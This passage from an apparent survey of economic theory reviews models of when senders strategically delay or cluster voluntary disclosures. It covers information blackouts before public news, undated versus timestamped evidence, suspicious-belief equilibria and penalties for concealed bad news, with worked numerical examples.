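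Senders with better news are therefore willing to disclose it until closer to the date. In this example, a sender with a value above 70 never waits, because silence can never yield more than 70. Under a normal distribution there is no such ceiling, so the disclosure threshold rises without limit as the date approaches, and waiting eventually becomes better for any value. Acharya and colleagues call the result an "information blackout" and expect voluntary disclosures to be very rare just before public news whose date everyone knows. The threshold may fall at first, as it does without public news, and then rise as the date gets close.

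Silence before a scheduled announcement is weak evidence for this mechanism by itself. Libgober and colleagues note that managers may be legally required to stay silent before a public offering of shares or the end of a business quarter. Such rules would produce a similar gap in announcements even if no manager wanted to wait. A better test would be whether, in periods with no legal restriction, managers stop announcing moderately good news before they stop announcing very good news.

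The quiet period strengthens the clustering. Under Theorem II, any public news, however good, has some chance of triggering an immediate disclosure, and that chance falls steadily as the news improves. The threshold is so high just before the announcement that it must drop afterwards, so senders who became informed during the quiet period can disclose any information that is now above it.

Under Theorem III, good public news can slow disclosure by senders who learn their own news only afterward. In the numerical case, public news of +2 raised the silence value to 0.32, but the silence value would have been only 0.22 if the news had come before anyone could act. The difference arises because some senders with values between −0.21 and 0.22 had already disclosed. Their values would have lowered the average of the silent group, so their absence raises it. A sender who learns a value of 0.3 just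 after the news can therefore hide it, but would have revealed it at once without the early disclosures.

The slowdown occurs only if the news is good enough to put the new threshold above the lowest one before the news. Otherwise the early disclosures don't affect who is silent now, and the later rate of disclosure doesn't depend on the news. The slowdown is also temporary. According to the earlier version of the paper, the threshold keeps falling and eventually joins the path it would have followed if the public news had come first.

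### If nobody knows when the public news will arrive

Unlike government statistics and company earnings, news of a rival's failed trial usually has no scheduled publication date. Acharya and colleagues consider public news that is equally likely to arrive on any day, however long the sender has already waited. Because no known date is approaching, waiting does not become less harmful to the sender over time, so the quiet period disappears.

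With the earlier numbers, a sender with a value of 60 loses 10 for each day of silence. If the public news arrives that day, the sender can expect to gain 150 over the next 30 days. Waiting is worthwhile if the daily chance of arrival is above one in fifteen. This comparison is the same each day except that the silence value keeps falling, so the sender loses more with each further day of silence, and the threshold falls gradually instead of rising sharply.

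Senders can still wait, however, and they disclose only if their value is sufficiently above what silence gives them today. So some are still waiting when the public news arrives, and bad news still prompts them to disclose. The quiet period and the burst of announcements are therefore separate predictions. An industry with bursts after unscheduled bad news but no quiet periods would not contradict the theory.

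### Other senders as the source of news

The public news might come from another firm. If that firm can't choose when to report, as with a compulsory earnings announcement, the model applies directly, and poor earnings at one company should prompt voluntary announcements by others in the same industry. The problem is harder when each firm chooses when to disclose and knows that the others are choosing too. Acharya and colleagues set up this problem for two firms but did not solve it. Their claim that bad news from one firm would prompt the other to disclose was a conjecture, as Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2014) point out in *Multi-firm voluntary disclosures for correlated operations*.

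Back, Carlin and Kazempour (2021), in *The Asset Pricing Implications of Plausible Deniability*, solve the case with two firms and risk-averse investors. Each firm learns its value at a random time, uniformly distributed before a final date, and the two values are correlated. At each moment, a silent firm compares the gain from disclosing now with the chance that the other firm will disclose something good enough to raise the silence value. For a firm at its threshold, only a value higher than its own can do this.

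They find that the gap between the threshold and the silence value is zero when the firms' values are unrelated or perfectly correlated, and positive in between, just as with outside news. But the gap is much smaller than in the table above. In their example, it stays below 2% of the share price, where the standard deviation of a firm's value is about 15% of the price. In the table, the gap at a correlation of 0.5 is about half a standard deviation. One likely reason for the difference is that the other firm may not disclose for a long time, while the public news in the table is certain to arrive within days.

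If two drug companies are testing similar compounds and neither has reported, investors become more pessimistic about both than they would be about one silent company alone. This lowers the silence value, especially when the firms are closely related. The lower value pushes a firm towards disclosure, while the option to wait holds it back. In simulations by Back and colleagues, the first of the two disclosures generally comes earlier than a lone firm's would, and the second comes later. This is partly because the earlier of two random arrival times is usually earlier than a single one.

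Their model also confirms the conjecture about clustering, since the second disclosure follows the first sooner, on average, when the first is relatively bad. A poor announcement lowers what investors expect of the silent firm, which may then prefer to disclose its own result, whereas a good announcement makes silence more attractive. The solution covers only two firms because, with more, investors would have to track several past thresholds at once.

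Gietzmann and Ostaszewski do allow any number of firms, but have them all decide at a single date. When the firms' prospects move together, the chance of good news from the others leads each firm to set a higher threshold and disclose less, which the paper calls a "bandwagon" effect. Firms with less precise information than average also face pressure to disclose more. The model supports the idea that senders hide behind their peers, but it has no bearing on bursts because no firm can respond to another's announcement.

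### Clustering when senders learn together

An older explanation of bursts makes the opposite assumption about what the senders have in common. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) starts from cases in which one firm's announcement seemed to prompt others. After Citibank disclosed how many of its loans to developing countries were in default, other large banks did the same. After Chambers Development took a write-off on its waste disposal arrangements, other waste management firms followed.

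In their model, the firms' values are unrelated, but the firms tend to become informed together. As Acharya and colleagues describe it, more disclosures in the first period lead to more in the second, because investors conclude that the firms still silent probably have news too. In the static uniform example, suppose investors think a silent firm has a 50% chance of being informed. If several of its peers then disclose and investors raise their estimate to 90%, the disclosure threshold falls from 0.414 to 0.240, so an informed firm with a value of 0.3 would now disclose.

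It matters only that the peers had something to announce, not whether their results were good or bad, since the firm's own value is unrelated to theirs. Good announcements therefore set off others as readily as bad ones. In the model of Acharya and colleagues, by contrast, the arrival of a firm's information is independent of the public news, and the effect depends on whether that news is good or bad.

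The Citibank case fits either explanation. The banks had probably learned about the defaults at around the same time, and their losses had common causes. Since the news was bad, the case cannot show whether good news would have prompted a similar run of disclosures. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would need to compare how firms respond to good and bad announcements by their peers, as later studies of earnings warnings have tried to do.

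Even if only bad announcements cluster, firms may not have been withholding news, because they may learn more bad news during a downturn. Acharya and colleagues raise this possibility in their introduction and then exclude it by assumption. Bursts can also occur without outside news if the evidence carries no verifiable date, as in Kolb and Zhou's work. A convincing test of strategic delay would need a record of when each firm became informed.

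## What a late disclosure tells the receiver

In the models so far, the receiver interprets evidence the same way whenever it appears. If a drug company shows a trial result worth 0.2, investors value the firm at 0.2, whether the result comes out on day 28 or day 60. They may suspect that the managers delayed the disclosure, but once the result is out, that suspicion doesn't affect the valuation, because the company has no other result to hide and the drug's value hasn't changed since the trial ended.

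Lateness matters when either condition fails. A sender who shows one finding may be hiding another, or what the evidence describes may have changed since the sender obtained it. These two cases work differently, and a late disclosure does not always count against the sender.

### Two findings about a fixed value

In *Not only what but also when*, Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2014) study a manager who may learn more than one signal about a firm and whose payoff rises with the share price in each of two periods. The firm's value is constant and independent of when the manager learns the signals. The main result, as Kremer and colleagues describe it, is that the market's second-period valuation of the same signal is higher if the manager disclosed it in the second period than if the manager had disclosed it in the first.

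Suppose two drug companies each have two trials under way. By the end of the year, each has published one result. The results are equally good, but one company published in spring and the other in autumn. Investors then value the autumn company more highly. Guttman and colleagues call this perhaps surprising, because learning something late is neither good nor bad news about the firm.

Since the published results mean the same thing, the difference must lie in what investors believe about the other trial. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) shows that a sender does worse, whatever evidence it has, when the receiver believes it has more. Suppose a firm's value is the sum of two findings, each uniform on 0 to 1, and the firm discloses one worth 0.8. If investors are 90% sure that the managers also know the other finding, the static formula values the undisclosed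 finding at 0.240, and the firm is worth 1.04. If investors are only 50% sure, the undisclosed finding is valued at 0.414 and the firm at 1.21. Rappoport cites a similar pattern in criminal trials, where jurors who know more about forensic science are less likely to convict on the same evidence, presumably because they expect the prosecutor to have more of it.

Rappoport counts the two-period model among several that rest on this idea, in which senders act early to face less suspicion later. Both companies have had the whole year to learn their other result, but they behaved differently in spring. The autumn company said nothing then, although a company that already had a decent result would often have published it. Its silence can therefore rule out some hidden results that remain possible for the spring company. If those results are worse than average, ruling them out raises the receiver's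 estimate.

Some managers disclose early even though late disclosure brings a higher price, because they also care about the first-period price and waiting gives up whatever the disclosure would have added to it.

*Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* extends the same concern about hidden evidence to a chain of people. Each person receives one signal about a fixed state, passes a selection of signals to a successor, and wants that successor to be optimistic. Occasionally a handover fails and the record restarts from nothing. The successor sees which signals were passed on but not their order, and doesn't know when the last failure happened. Each good signal therefore suggests that more time has passed since that failure, during which bad signals may have arrived and been withheld.

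Suppose a good signal has a 60% chance of appearing in the good state and a 30% chance in the bad state. On its own, it doubles the odds that the state is good. If senders pass on only good signals, the model implies that one more good signal multiplies the odds by 1.63 when half of all handovers succeed, but by only 1.16 when nine in ten do. The effect is smaller because a longer record leaves more room for omissions, whereas a disclosure in Dye's model leaves nothing hidden. A weaker good signal can even lower the successor's belief that the state is good, so senders drop it.

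Kolb and Zhou point out that missing dates matter in this chain even though the state never changes, because the receiver has to infer what the sender could have concealed. Dates would reveal any gaps in the record. Rappoport has a related result about an entrepreneur who gathers evidence gradually and can show some of it to an investor before the investment decision. Whatever the investor's preferences and prior beliefs, these early disclosures have no benefit exactly when the final evidence reveals the sequence of investigations behind it. For example, a performance test on a prototype reveals this sequence because the prototype must be built before it can be tested.

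### Dated evidence about a changing state

Kolb and Zhou drop the second finding and instead let the state change, switching at random between good and bad. At a random date the sender obtains one piece of evidence showing the state at that moment, and can disclose it then, later or never. The sender wants the receiver to believe that the current state is good, and cares less about the receiver's beliefs further in the future. In one version the evidence carries a timestamp that verifies when the sender obtained it, as medical test results and audit reports often do. In the other version the receiver sees what the evidence shows but has to guess its age.

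In this example, a machine is either sound or faulty, and it switches from either condition to the other after a month on average. The owner receives a single inspection report, after two months on average, and buyers initially think both conditions are equally likely. In the model, both switching rates are 1 per month, the arrival rate is 0.5 per month and the prior is one half.

Old reports say less about the machine's current condition. If a report is a months old, the probability that the machine is sound now is ½(1 + exp(−2a)) after a good report and ½(1 − exp(−2a)) after a bad one:

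| Age of the report | Probability sound now, good report | Probability sound now, bad report |
|---|---|---|
| New | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Half a month | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 month | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 1.16 months | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2 months | 0.51 | 0.49 |

When reports are timestamped, an owner who has a good report shows it at once. Buyers can see the report's date, so their belief after disclosure doesn't depend on how long the owner waited. Waiting only means that they think less of the machine until then.

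A new bad report would cut the buyers' belief to zero, so the owner holds it back. But the report becomes less damaging every day, and eventually showing it is no worse than silence. To find that date, we need to know what buyers think of a silent owner. Some silent owners have no report, and their machines are sound with probability one half. The others have bad reports younger than some cutoff age a, since owners have already shown any older ones. At the cutoff, a bad report must leave buyers with the same belief as silence does. Kolb and Zhou's condition then becomes

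4 · exp(−2a) = ∫ exp(w/2) · (exp(−2w) − exp(−2a)) dw, with w running from 0 to a

The left side measures how much better the prospects of owners without a report are than those at the cutoff. The right side measures how much worse the prospects are for owners with newer bad reports, where w is the age of the report. The condition simplifies to

4 · exp(−1.5a) + 3 · exp(−2a) = 1

which gives a = 1.16 months, or about five weeks. The silence belief starts at 0.50, drops to 0.46 after half a month and settles at 0.45 once the first bad reports are old enough to come out. From then on, 28% of silent owners are holding a bad report.

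After disclosing, the owner does strictly better than by staying silent, because buyers' belief keeps rising towards 0.50 as the report ages further, while silence would have kept it at 0.45. Silence counts against the owner because buyers allow for a hidden bad report. There is only ever one report, so once buyers have seen it, they can't suspect the owner of hiding another. The best disclosure date doesn't depend on the owner's patience, since silence is better every day before it and disclosure is better every day after it.

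In the fixed-value model, two firms with equally bad news announce it on the same day, however long each has known. In this model, each owner measures the wait from the date on the report, so an owner who received an equally bad report a week earlier also discloses it a week earlier. Each owner waits until the report would no longer lower the buyers' belief, so its disclosure doesn't surprise the market for the worse.

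The delay also depends on buyers' initial confidence that the machine is sound. If they start 90% confident, an owner who gets a bad report on the first day waits 1.43 months, because silence is worth more. If they start only 10% confident, the owner waits 0.59 months. For reports that arrive much later, the wait approaches 1.16 months in both cases, since the starting belief no longer matters. If reports arrive twice as fast and buyers start 50% confident, the delay shortens to 0.88 months and silence is worth 0.41. If the fault never repaired itself, a bad report would stay damaging forever and the owner would never show it.

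Kolb and Zhou prove that the equilibrium with timestamps is unique and that the minimum principle still holds at every date.

### Good evidence without a date

If the report carries no date, an owner with a good report can wait a few days before showing it and hope that buyers take it for new. Kolb and Zhou give the example of salespeople who hold a deal that is ready to close until the next reporting period. The recorded date of the sale does not show when the demand arose, so a date on a document does not help if it records the wrong event.

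In the machine example, suppose buyers start 90% confident and the owner discounts the future at a rate of 0.5 a month. If buyers expected good reports to come out at once, an owner who got one on the first day would gain by waiting three days. Waiting keeps buyers' belief at roughly 0.9 or a little less for those three days instead of nearly 1, a loss of about 0.01 in belief-months. When the report comes out, buyers think it is new and raise their belief to 1. If the owner had disclosed on the first day, the belief would have faded to 0.91 by then. The advantage of the higher belief shrinks over the following weeks but is worth about 0.035 in total, more than the loss from waiting.

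For a very short delay ε, the cost is (1 − p) · ε, where p is the prior belief that the state is good. Write d for the rate at which a good state turns bad, u for the rate at which a bad one recovers, and r for the discount rate. The gain from looking fresher is then d · ε / (u + d + r), and waiting pays if

p > (u + r) / (u + d + r)

In the example, the cutoff prior is 0.6. Above it, there is no equilibrium in which senders disclose all good evidence immediately from the start. A confident receiver thinks well of a sender even when the sender is silent, so the sender loses little by delaying good evidence. Patient senders wait at lower priors because they care more about the weeks after disclosure.

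Buyers understand this, and will not treat every good report as new. To find out what happens then, Kolb and Zhou simplify the problem by making the bad state permanent, so that nobody ever wants to show bad evidence. They construct an equilibrium with up to three phases:

- Stockpiling. Nobody discloses good evidence, and the receiver comes to think it increasingly likely that the sender is holding some.
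- Gradual release (which they call "purging"). Senders disclose at random, at a rate that depends on the date but not on the age of their evidence.
- Transparency. Senders disclose good evidence as soon as they get it.

All three phases occur if the prior is above (r + d/2)/(r + d). Between that level and r/(r + d), the game starts with gradual release, and below r/(r + d) it is transparent from the beginning.

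One of their examples has d and r both equal to 0.5 a month, evidence that arrives after half a month on average, and a prior of 0.95. The two cutoffs are 0.75 and 0.5, so all three phases occur. Solving the equations gives the following path:

| Month | Phase | Silence belief | Belief on seeing good evidence | Silence belief if evidence were dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stockpiling begins | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
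| 0.56 | Gradual release begins | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 1.0 | Gradual release | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| 1.8 | Transparency begins | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

When stockpiling ends, the receiver thinks there is a 57% chance that the sender is withholding good evidence. Until then, senders withhold good evidence even though showing it would immediately raise the receiver's belief. They never do this when the evidence is dated.

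Senders stop stockpiling evidence because silence becomes less attractive. The state may have turned bad in the meantime, so the silence belief falls and each further day of waiting hurts them more. But they can't all disclose at once. If everyone holding old evidence disclosed it on the same day, the receiver would treat it as a mixture of ages and raise its belief, but not to 1. A sender who waited a moment longer would seem to have brand-new evidence, so nobody would want to disclose on that day.

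Gradual release avoids this by making senders indifferent between disclosing and waiting. To keep them indifferent while the silence belief falls, the receiver must eventually read disclosures more and more favourably. The receiver does so because the release speeds up and clears out the old evidence, so the evidence still to come is newer on average. In the table, the belief on seeing good evidence drops to 0.78 and then climbs back to 1. In the last part of this phase, a later disclosure therefore counts in the sender's favour because it suggests that the sender's only piece of evidence is newer. In the two-period model, a later disclosure helps because the date changes the receiver's view of a second finding.

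The minimum principle fails temporarily when evidence is undated. If evidence is dated, silent senders have either no evidence or bad evidence. If it is undated, some silent senders have good evidence, which raises the group's average. In the table, silence after 0.56 months is worth 0.72 without dates and 0.55 with them. This difference disappears once no sender is still withholding good evidence.

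In one of the other equilibria, senders release the oldest evidence first, so the date of disclosure effectively reveals the evidence's age. Transparency begins later in this equilibrium than in the three-phase one if the prior is above the upper cutoff. The general results do not depend on a particular pattern of release. With a high enough prior, senders must hold back some good evidence early on, and the stockpile must be empty at some later date.

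### Bad evidence without a date

If the bad state is again reversible, a timestamp would let the machine's owner show that a bad report was five weeks old and no longer meant much. Without one, buyers average over the report's possible ages, and seeing it always lowers their belief at first. The owner can still gain later, because disclosure removes the suspicion that silence creates. Since the loss comes before the gain, impatient senders delay showing bad evidence.

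Kolb and Zhou study equilibria in which senders disclose good evidence at once and the age of bad evidence does not affect when senders disclose it. They show that for any period, however long, a sufficiently impatient sender will disclose no bad evidence during it. With timestamps, the delay does not depend on how impatient the sender is.

Senders can't disclose bad evidence continuously. If they disclosed it as soon as they got it from some date onwards, the receiver would assume that any evidence disclosed after that date was new and cut the belief to zero. The receiver also wouldn't suspect a silent sender of hiding bad evidence, so anyone who had some would prefer to stay silent. Time has to pass between disclosures for the hidden evidence to age and become less damaging on average.

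This leads to an equilibrium in which bad evidence comes out in bursts at regular intervals. In one of Kolb and Zhou's examples, restated in terms of the machine, the machine's condition still changes once a month on average, but the report now arrives after only three days on average, and the owner is very impatient, with a discount rate of 5 a month. A burst then occurs every twelve days.

Just after a burst, buyers know that a silent owner has no report, and their belief is 0.50. The belief falls to about 0.20 after a week without a good report, then rises to 0.24 by day twelve because any hidden bad report is getting older. On that day, every owner with a bad report discloses it. The belief goes to 0.23 for those who disclose and returns to 0.50 for those who stay silent.

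Owners disclose even though silence would at first bring a rating of 0.50, because buyers will soon grow suspicious again. Within about three and a half days, an owner who kept quiet would have a lower rating than one who disclosed, and by the next burst the ratings would be 0.24 for the silent owner and 0.38 for the other. If bursts came closer together, the evidence would be newer and owners would lose more by showing it, so they would skip bursts. If bursts were too far apart, owners would disclose before the next one was due.

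These bursts can occur without outside news, unlike the clusters in the model of Acharya and colleagues, and even though the senders' information arrives at a steady rate. Only the receiver's expectations determine the burst dates. This makes the prediction hard to test, because a shared reporting calendar or several senders learning something together could also produce a burst without outside news.

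The bursts also depend on how the receiver would react to bad evidence that appears on an unexpected day. In the example, the receiver assumes the evidence could be of any age. If the receiver instead assumes it is new, there is an equilibrium in which very impatient senders never disclose bad evidence.

Silence is worth at least as much without timestamps as with them, even though the owner withholds bad evidence for longer. With timestamps, the impatient owner in the example would disclose a bad report once it was about a week old, and silence would be worth 0.20 in the long run. In the burst version, silence is always worth at least that much, and usually more. The owner still withholds the old reports that would have been disclosed with timestamps, and because these are less damaging than new ones, they raise the average of the silent group.

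Kolb and Zhou assume that evidence arrives only once, but they show that senders still hold back good evidence at high priors when several pieces can arrive, at least if the bad state is permanent. For dated evidence, they only conjecture that senders would still disclose good evidence immediately. It is less clear how senders would handle bad evidence when more may follow, because disclosing one bad report would no longer end the receiver's suspicion.

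### Who loses when dates are missing

On average, the sender gains nothing from choosing when to disclose. If the receiver correctly anticipates the sender's strategy, the receiver's average belief at each date equals the actual probability that the state is good. Withholding evidence, showing it at once or releasing it in bursts only shifts belief between the cases where the evidence is good and those where it is bad. The same is true in the static model. A sender would therefore gain nothing by committing to a disclosure policy in advance.

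Individual senders gain or lose from the absence of timestamps, depending on their evidence. In the three-phase equilibrium, senders with bad evidence do at least as well as they would with timestamps, because some senders with good evidence also stay silent. Those with good evidence do worse on average. In the burst equilibrium, the reverse is true. A sender who had not yet learned anything would have no reason to oppose a rule requiring timestamps, but might well object after seeing the evidence.

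Receivers can be worse off when evidence is undated. Kolb and Zhou measure a receiver's loss as the squared error of their estimate of the true state. In the three-phase example, the average squared error at the end of stockpiling is about 0.20, compared with 0.18 if the evidence were dated. Part of the harm in the model is direct, because receivers don't know how much weight to give undated evidence. The rest comes from the sender's response, since the sender discloses good evidence later and may disclose bad evidence much later or never. Requiring dates on documents could therefore speed up disclosure, even if disclosure stayed voluntary.

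### Why the models disagree about lateness

In all these models the receiver can check evidence as soon as the sender shows it. *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2018) considers a sender whose material takes time to check. The sender is either good or bad, wants to look good by a fixed deadline, and privately learns whether and when it can start releasing information. An early release allows longer scrutiny, which a bad sender has more reason to fear. In equilibrium, bad senders therefore release later than good ones, and an early release is a sign of credibility.

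Suppose investigators have a 20% chance each week of exposing a false claim, and true and false claims are equally common. A false claim made ten weeks before an election has an 11% chance of surviving until polling day, so if nobody has exposed a claim of that age, voters can be 90% confident that it is true. If liars were no more likely than others to wait until the last week, voters could be only 56% confident in an unexposed claim made one week before the election. Liars are more likely to wait, so voters should be less confident than that.

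Gratton and colleagues find support for the model in the timing of American share offerings and presidential scandals. Holden (2020) reports in *Vital Signs* that fake scandals are more common close to elections. One example is the October 1980 claim that President Jimmy Carter's brother was a Libyan agent.

Whether lateness helps or harms a sender depends on what the receiver still doesn't know once the evidence is out:

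| Model | What the evidence describes | What stays uncertain after disclosure | How lateness counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acharya and colleagues | A fixed value, in a single finding | Nothing | Not at all |
| Guttman and colleagues | A fixed value, in up to two findings | Whether the sender is hiding another finding | For the sender |
| Kolb and Zhou, dated | A changing state | Whether the state has changed since a known date | Weakens good evidence and makes bad evidence harmless |
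| Kolb and Zhou, undated | A changing state | The age of the evidence as well | Depends on when the receiver expects old evidence to come out |
| Gratton and colleagues | The sender's fixed type | Whether the material will survive checking | Against the sender |

Timestamps matter in Kolb and Zhou's model only because the state changes. If the state were fixed, senders would show good evidence at once and never show bad evidence, with or without a timestamp. In the fixed-value model of Acharya and colleagues, moderately bad news does come out eventually, because evidence can take many values and a sender with a value of 0.3 gains by being distinguished from senders with 0.1. Kolb and Zhou allow only two values, so all bad evidence is equally bad and nobody holding it can gain by showing it.

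Kremer and colleagues explain in similar terms why their findings on late disclosure differ from those of Guttman and colleagues. In the Kremer model, the firm's value keeps changing, and evidence about it has a date. When a manager discloses evidence late, the market knows that it is late and that the firm's value has since changed. The market therefore learns less from an old figure than from a current one. For most of their analysis, Kremer and colleagues assume that a manager must disclose evidence at once or never.

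## Why a sender may disclose bad news early

In the fixed-value model, a manager who holds back a trial result loses little by staying silent, because the result can still be published next month and will mean the same thing then. The manager loses more if the evidence can't be saved for later or if someone punishes concealment.

### Evidence that the sender must show now or never

In the model of Kremer and colleagues, the firm's value moves up or down by a random amount each period, with an average change of zero. Each period, the manager has a fixed chance of learning the current value and can disclose it only in that period. The manager wants a high weighted sum of share prices over time.

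Their main result is that, in every period except the last, the disclosure threshold is below the silence price (the silence value in their setting). Some managers therefore reveal news that lowers the share price on the day. Before expected outside news, managers do the opposite and withhold values that would have raised the price.

One of their examples has two periods, a starting value of 100, changes with a standard deviation of 10, and a 90% chance of being informed each period. Solving it for three kinds of manager gives:

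| Manager cares about | First-period threshold | First-period silence price | Informed managers who disclose below the silence price | Silence price after a second silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost only the first price | 91.0 | 91.0 | 0% | 79.0 |
| Both prices equally | 90.4 | 91.0 | 2% | 78.8 |
| Only the second price | 87.5 | 91.6 | 9% | 78.5 |

In the middle row, a manager whose firm is worth 91.0 gets the same price today with or without disclosure. But if the manager discloses, investors start the next period knowing that the firm was worth 91.0, and the silence price then will be 82.0. If the manager stays silent, investors must allow for the possibility that the firm was worth 75 or less, and the next silence price will be 78.8. The manager may well face the silence price, because they may have no evidence to show next period or the firm's value may have fallen. On average,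 the next price is 91.0 after disclosure and 90.3 after silence.

The manager will therefore accept a slightly lower price today in order to disclose. At a value of 90.4, disclosing lowers today's price by 0.6 and raises next period's price by 0.6, so the manager is indifferent and 90.4 is the threshold. The loss the manager will accept today is modest when both prices matter equally, and larger when the manager cares mostly about the future price.

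A manager can gain by reducing investors' uncertainty without disliking risk. This holds even when investors value the firm at its expected worth, however uncertain they are. Investors price silent firms correctly on average, but they overprice some and underprice others. In the example, silent firms are worth 91.0 on average, and their average price next period is also 91.0. A manager hiding a value of 75 can expect a price of 81, while a firm worth 110 whose manager has no evidence can expect only 107. The managers with the worst news gain from being in the silent group, and the others lose, including the one whose firm is worth exactly 91.0.

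Kremer and colleagues prove the general result with a thought experiment. Suppose the manager whose value equals the silence price could secretly swap it for a random draw from the silent group. Silence would then be as good as disclosure. A random draw is better than a sure value with the same average, because the manager can later disclose a good outcome and hide a bad one. The manager can't make the swap, so silence is worse than disclosure.

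Acharya and colleagues found that a manager who cares mainly about today's price discloses earlier when outside news is expected, because the benefit of waiting comes only after the news. With the weights in the table, the same manager discloses less, because here the benefit of disclosing comes later.

### The suspicious belief principle

In the static model, the equilibrium disclosure rule gives the lowest silence value of any rule. With two periods, no single rule minimizes the silence value at both dates. In the example, the first-period silence price is lowest when the first-period threshold is 91.0, but the second-period silence price is lowest when that threshold is 87.5.

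Kremer and colleagues replace the minimum principle with a condition they call the "suspicious belief principle". Take any disclosure plan σ, and add up the silence prices that the manager would expect to collect before first disclosing, weighting each by how much that date matters. Write φ(σ, σ̂) for this total when the manager follows σ and investors believe the plan is σ̂. A plan σ* is an equilibrium exactly when, at the start and after any disclosure,

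φ(σ, σ*) ≤ φ(σ, σ) for every plan σ

Under any disclosure plan, silence gives the manager no higher a payoff with investors' equilibrium beliefs than it would if investors knew the plan. If investors always knew the plan, every plan would give the manager the same expected payoff, as in the static model. So if silence under some plan gave a higher payoff with equilibrium beliefs than with accurate ones, the manager could gain by switching to that plan unnoticed, and the equilibrium would not hold.

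When only one date matters to the manager, the condition reduces to the minimum principle. The last silence price is therefore lowest, and investors learn the most about the final value, when the manager cares only about the final price.

### What happens if old readings keep

The result depends heavily on the now-or-never assumption. If the manager could still disclose the first-period value in the second period, a manager whose firm is worth 90.5 could stay silent, get a price of 91.0 in the first period, and disclose the old value in the second if there is nothing better to disclose. Investors would then know as much about the past as if the manager had disclosed on time, and the price would be about 81.5 instead of 78.8, so early disclosure would have no advantage over late disclosure.

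Kremer and colleagues accept this in a footnote, where they write that in the two-period case the manager may go back to comparing only today's prices, and that their main finding relies on ruling this out. They defend ruling it out on legal grounds. American securities law requires firms to disclose current material information promptly, so a manager who produces an old figure also produces evidence of an offence. If the manager stays silent, there is no proof that the manager knew anything. They also mention that some evidence expires by itself. For example, the manager may be unable to prove that there was an outside offer to buy the firm once the offer has lapsed.

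These cases are real, but they are narrower than the model's general setting. A laboratory report does not expire, and the senders Kolb and Zhou study, who hold dated reports of this kind, wait to disclose bad evidence until it has aged. Another problem with the legal defence is that if late disclosure is incriminating, a manager who misses the first opportunity has a strong reason never to disclose.

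Whether a manager discloses bad news early also depends on what the evidence can prove. If the manager can show only the latest change in value, not the value itself, each change becomes a separate static problem. Investors add what they infer about this month's change to last month's price, so silence this month doesn't affect how they interpret silence next month. Kremer and colleagues find that the manager then never accepts a lower price this month.

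The result still holds if values drift upwards, grow in proportion or tend to return to a mean. It can fail if good firms face a more uncertain future than bad ones. Suppose a bad firm's value is settled while a good firm's could still swing widely. If the firm stays silent next period, its price might then be lower after revealing the good value than after revealing the bad one. In that case, a manager who cares little about today's price would reveal the bad value and hide the good one.

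### When everyone knows the sender is informed

A sender may disclose early at a loss even when investors are sure that it is informed. In a two-period model that Cyrus Aghamolla and Byeong-Je An published in 2021, investors know that the manager knows the firm's value, but disclosing it is costly. As Kremer and colleagues describe it, the manager weighs the cost against the benefit in each period, and may disclose in the first period even though this reduces the price. The manager stays silent when disclosure isn't worth its cost, as in the work of Jovanovic and Verrecchia. The result is more believable because it holds both when silence is due to cost and when it may be due to a lack of information, although in both models the manager looks ahead to how investors will price the firm later.

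Looking ahead can also discourage disclosure. *Intertemporal Dynamics of Corporate Voluntary Disclosures* (Einhorn and Ziv, 2008) models a repeated setting in which a firm that discloses voluntarily implicitly commits to similar disclosures in the future. A company that publishes a sales forecast this year will face awkward questions if it publishes none next year, so it may prefer not to start. This effect is absent from the random-walk model, where having evidence today does not affect the chance of having it tomorrow. If informed managers tend to stay informed, disclosing today lowers suspicion about the current value but raises suspicion about later silences.

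### Penalties that make silence good news

*No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) adds the risk that a sender is caught hiding bad news. One of its examples is the diabetes drug Avandia. Four employees of the drug's maker, GlaxoSmithKline, told the US government that the company had concealed two internal studies of the drug's risks, and in 2012 the company agreed to a $3 billion settlement.

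In one model, the firm's asset is either sound, with a value of 1, or faulty, with a value of 0. The manager always knows which, and investors know that the manager knows. Unraveling fails because proving that the asset is sound costs money, while admitting a fault is free. Outsiders may discover a fault at any time, and a manager who was hiding it is then penalized.

Without a penalty, managers never volunteer bad news. While a firm stays silent, its price slowly falls, because a fault may have appeared. Eventually the price is so low that managers of sound firms pay to prove that their firms are sound, and investors conclude that any firm still silent is faulty.

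A penalty for hiding a fault gives managers a reason to disclose it, but they can't all disclose at once. If investors expected every faulty firm to disclose on a given day, they would value a silent firm at 1, the value of a sound firm, and a manager with a fault would do better by hiding it. Marinovic and Varas show that managers must therefore disclose at random. When faults are permanent and proof of soundness is expensive enough, the price falls until it equals the expected penalty per unit of time, and then stays there. At that price, managers with a fault are indifferent between hiding and disclosing it, and some disclose.

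For example, let a fault appear after two years on average and let outsiders discover faults at a rate of 0.4 a year. The manager's benefit per year equals the share price, so a penalty of 1.5 wipes out a year and a half of the benefit from running a sound firm. The expected penalty for hiding is then 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 a year, and the price stops falling at 0.6. Solving the model for several penalties gives:

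| Penalty if caught | Lowest silence price | Months of silence before it gets there | Silent firms hiding a fault from then on | Average further wait until a hidden fault comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 15 | 40% | 9.6 months |
| 2 | 0.8 | 6 | 20% | 4.8 months |
| 2.25 | 0.9 | 3 | 10% | 2.4 months |
| 2.5 or more | 1 | none | 0% | none |

In the first row, managers with a fault disclose it at a rate of 0.85 a year once the price has reached 0.6. With each further month of silence, investors worry more that a new fault has appeared, but they are also reassured because an old one would probably have been disclosed by now. These two effects cancel, so the price stays flat.

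With that reassurance, investors view silence favorably enough that managers of sound firms no longer need to pay for proof. Penalties for hiding bad news thus reduce the disclosure of good news. A researcher who counted only voluntary announcements of good news could conclude that the law had made firms more secretive, even though investors knew more.

Marinovic and Varas conclude that a strict legal environment can be an efficient way to inform investors, particularly when proving good news would reveal secrets to competitors. The manager of a firm that starts out sound also expects to do better under a high enough penalty than under none, because the firm saves the cost of repeatedly proving that it is sound.

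The conclusion depends on voluntary confession ending the manager's liability. Marinovic and Varas acknowledge there is no consensus on whether it does in practice. If confession instead gives plaintiffs the facts they need to sue, a higher penalty makes confession less attractive.

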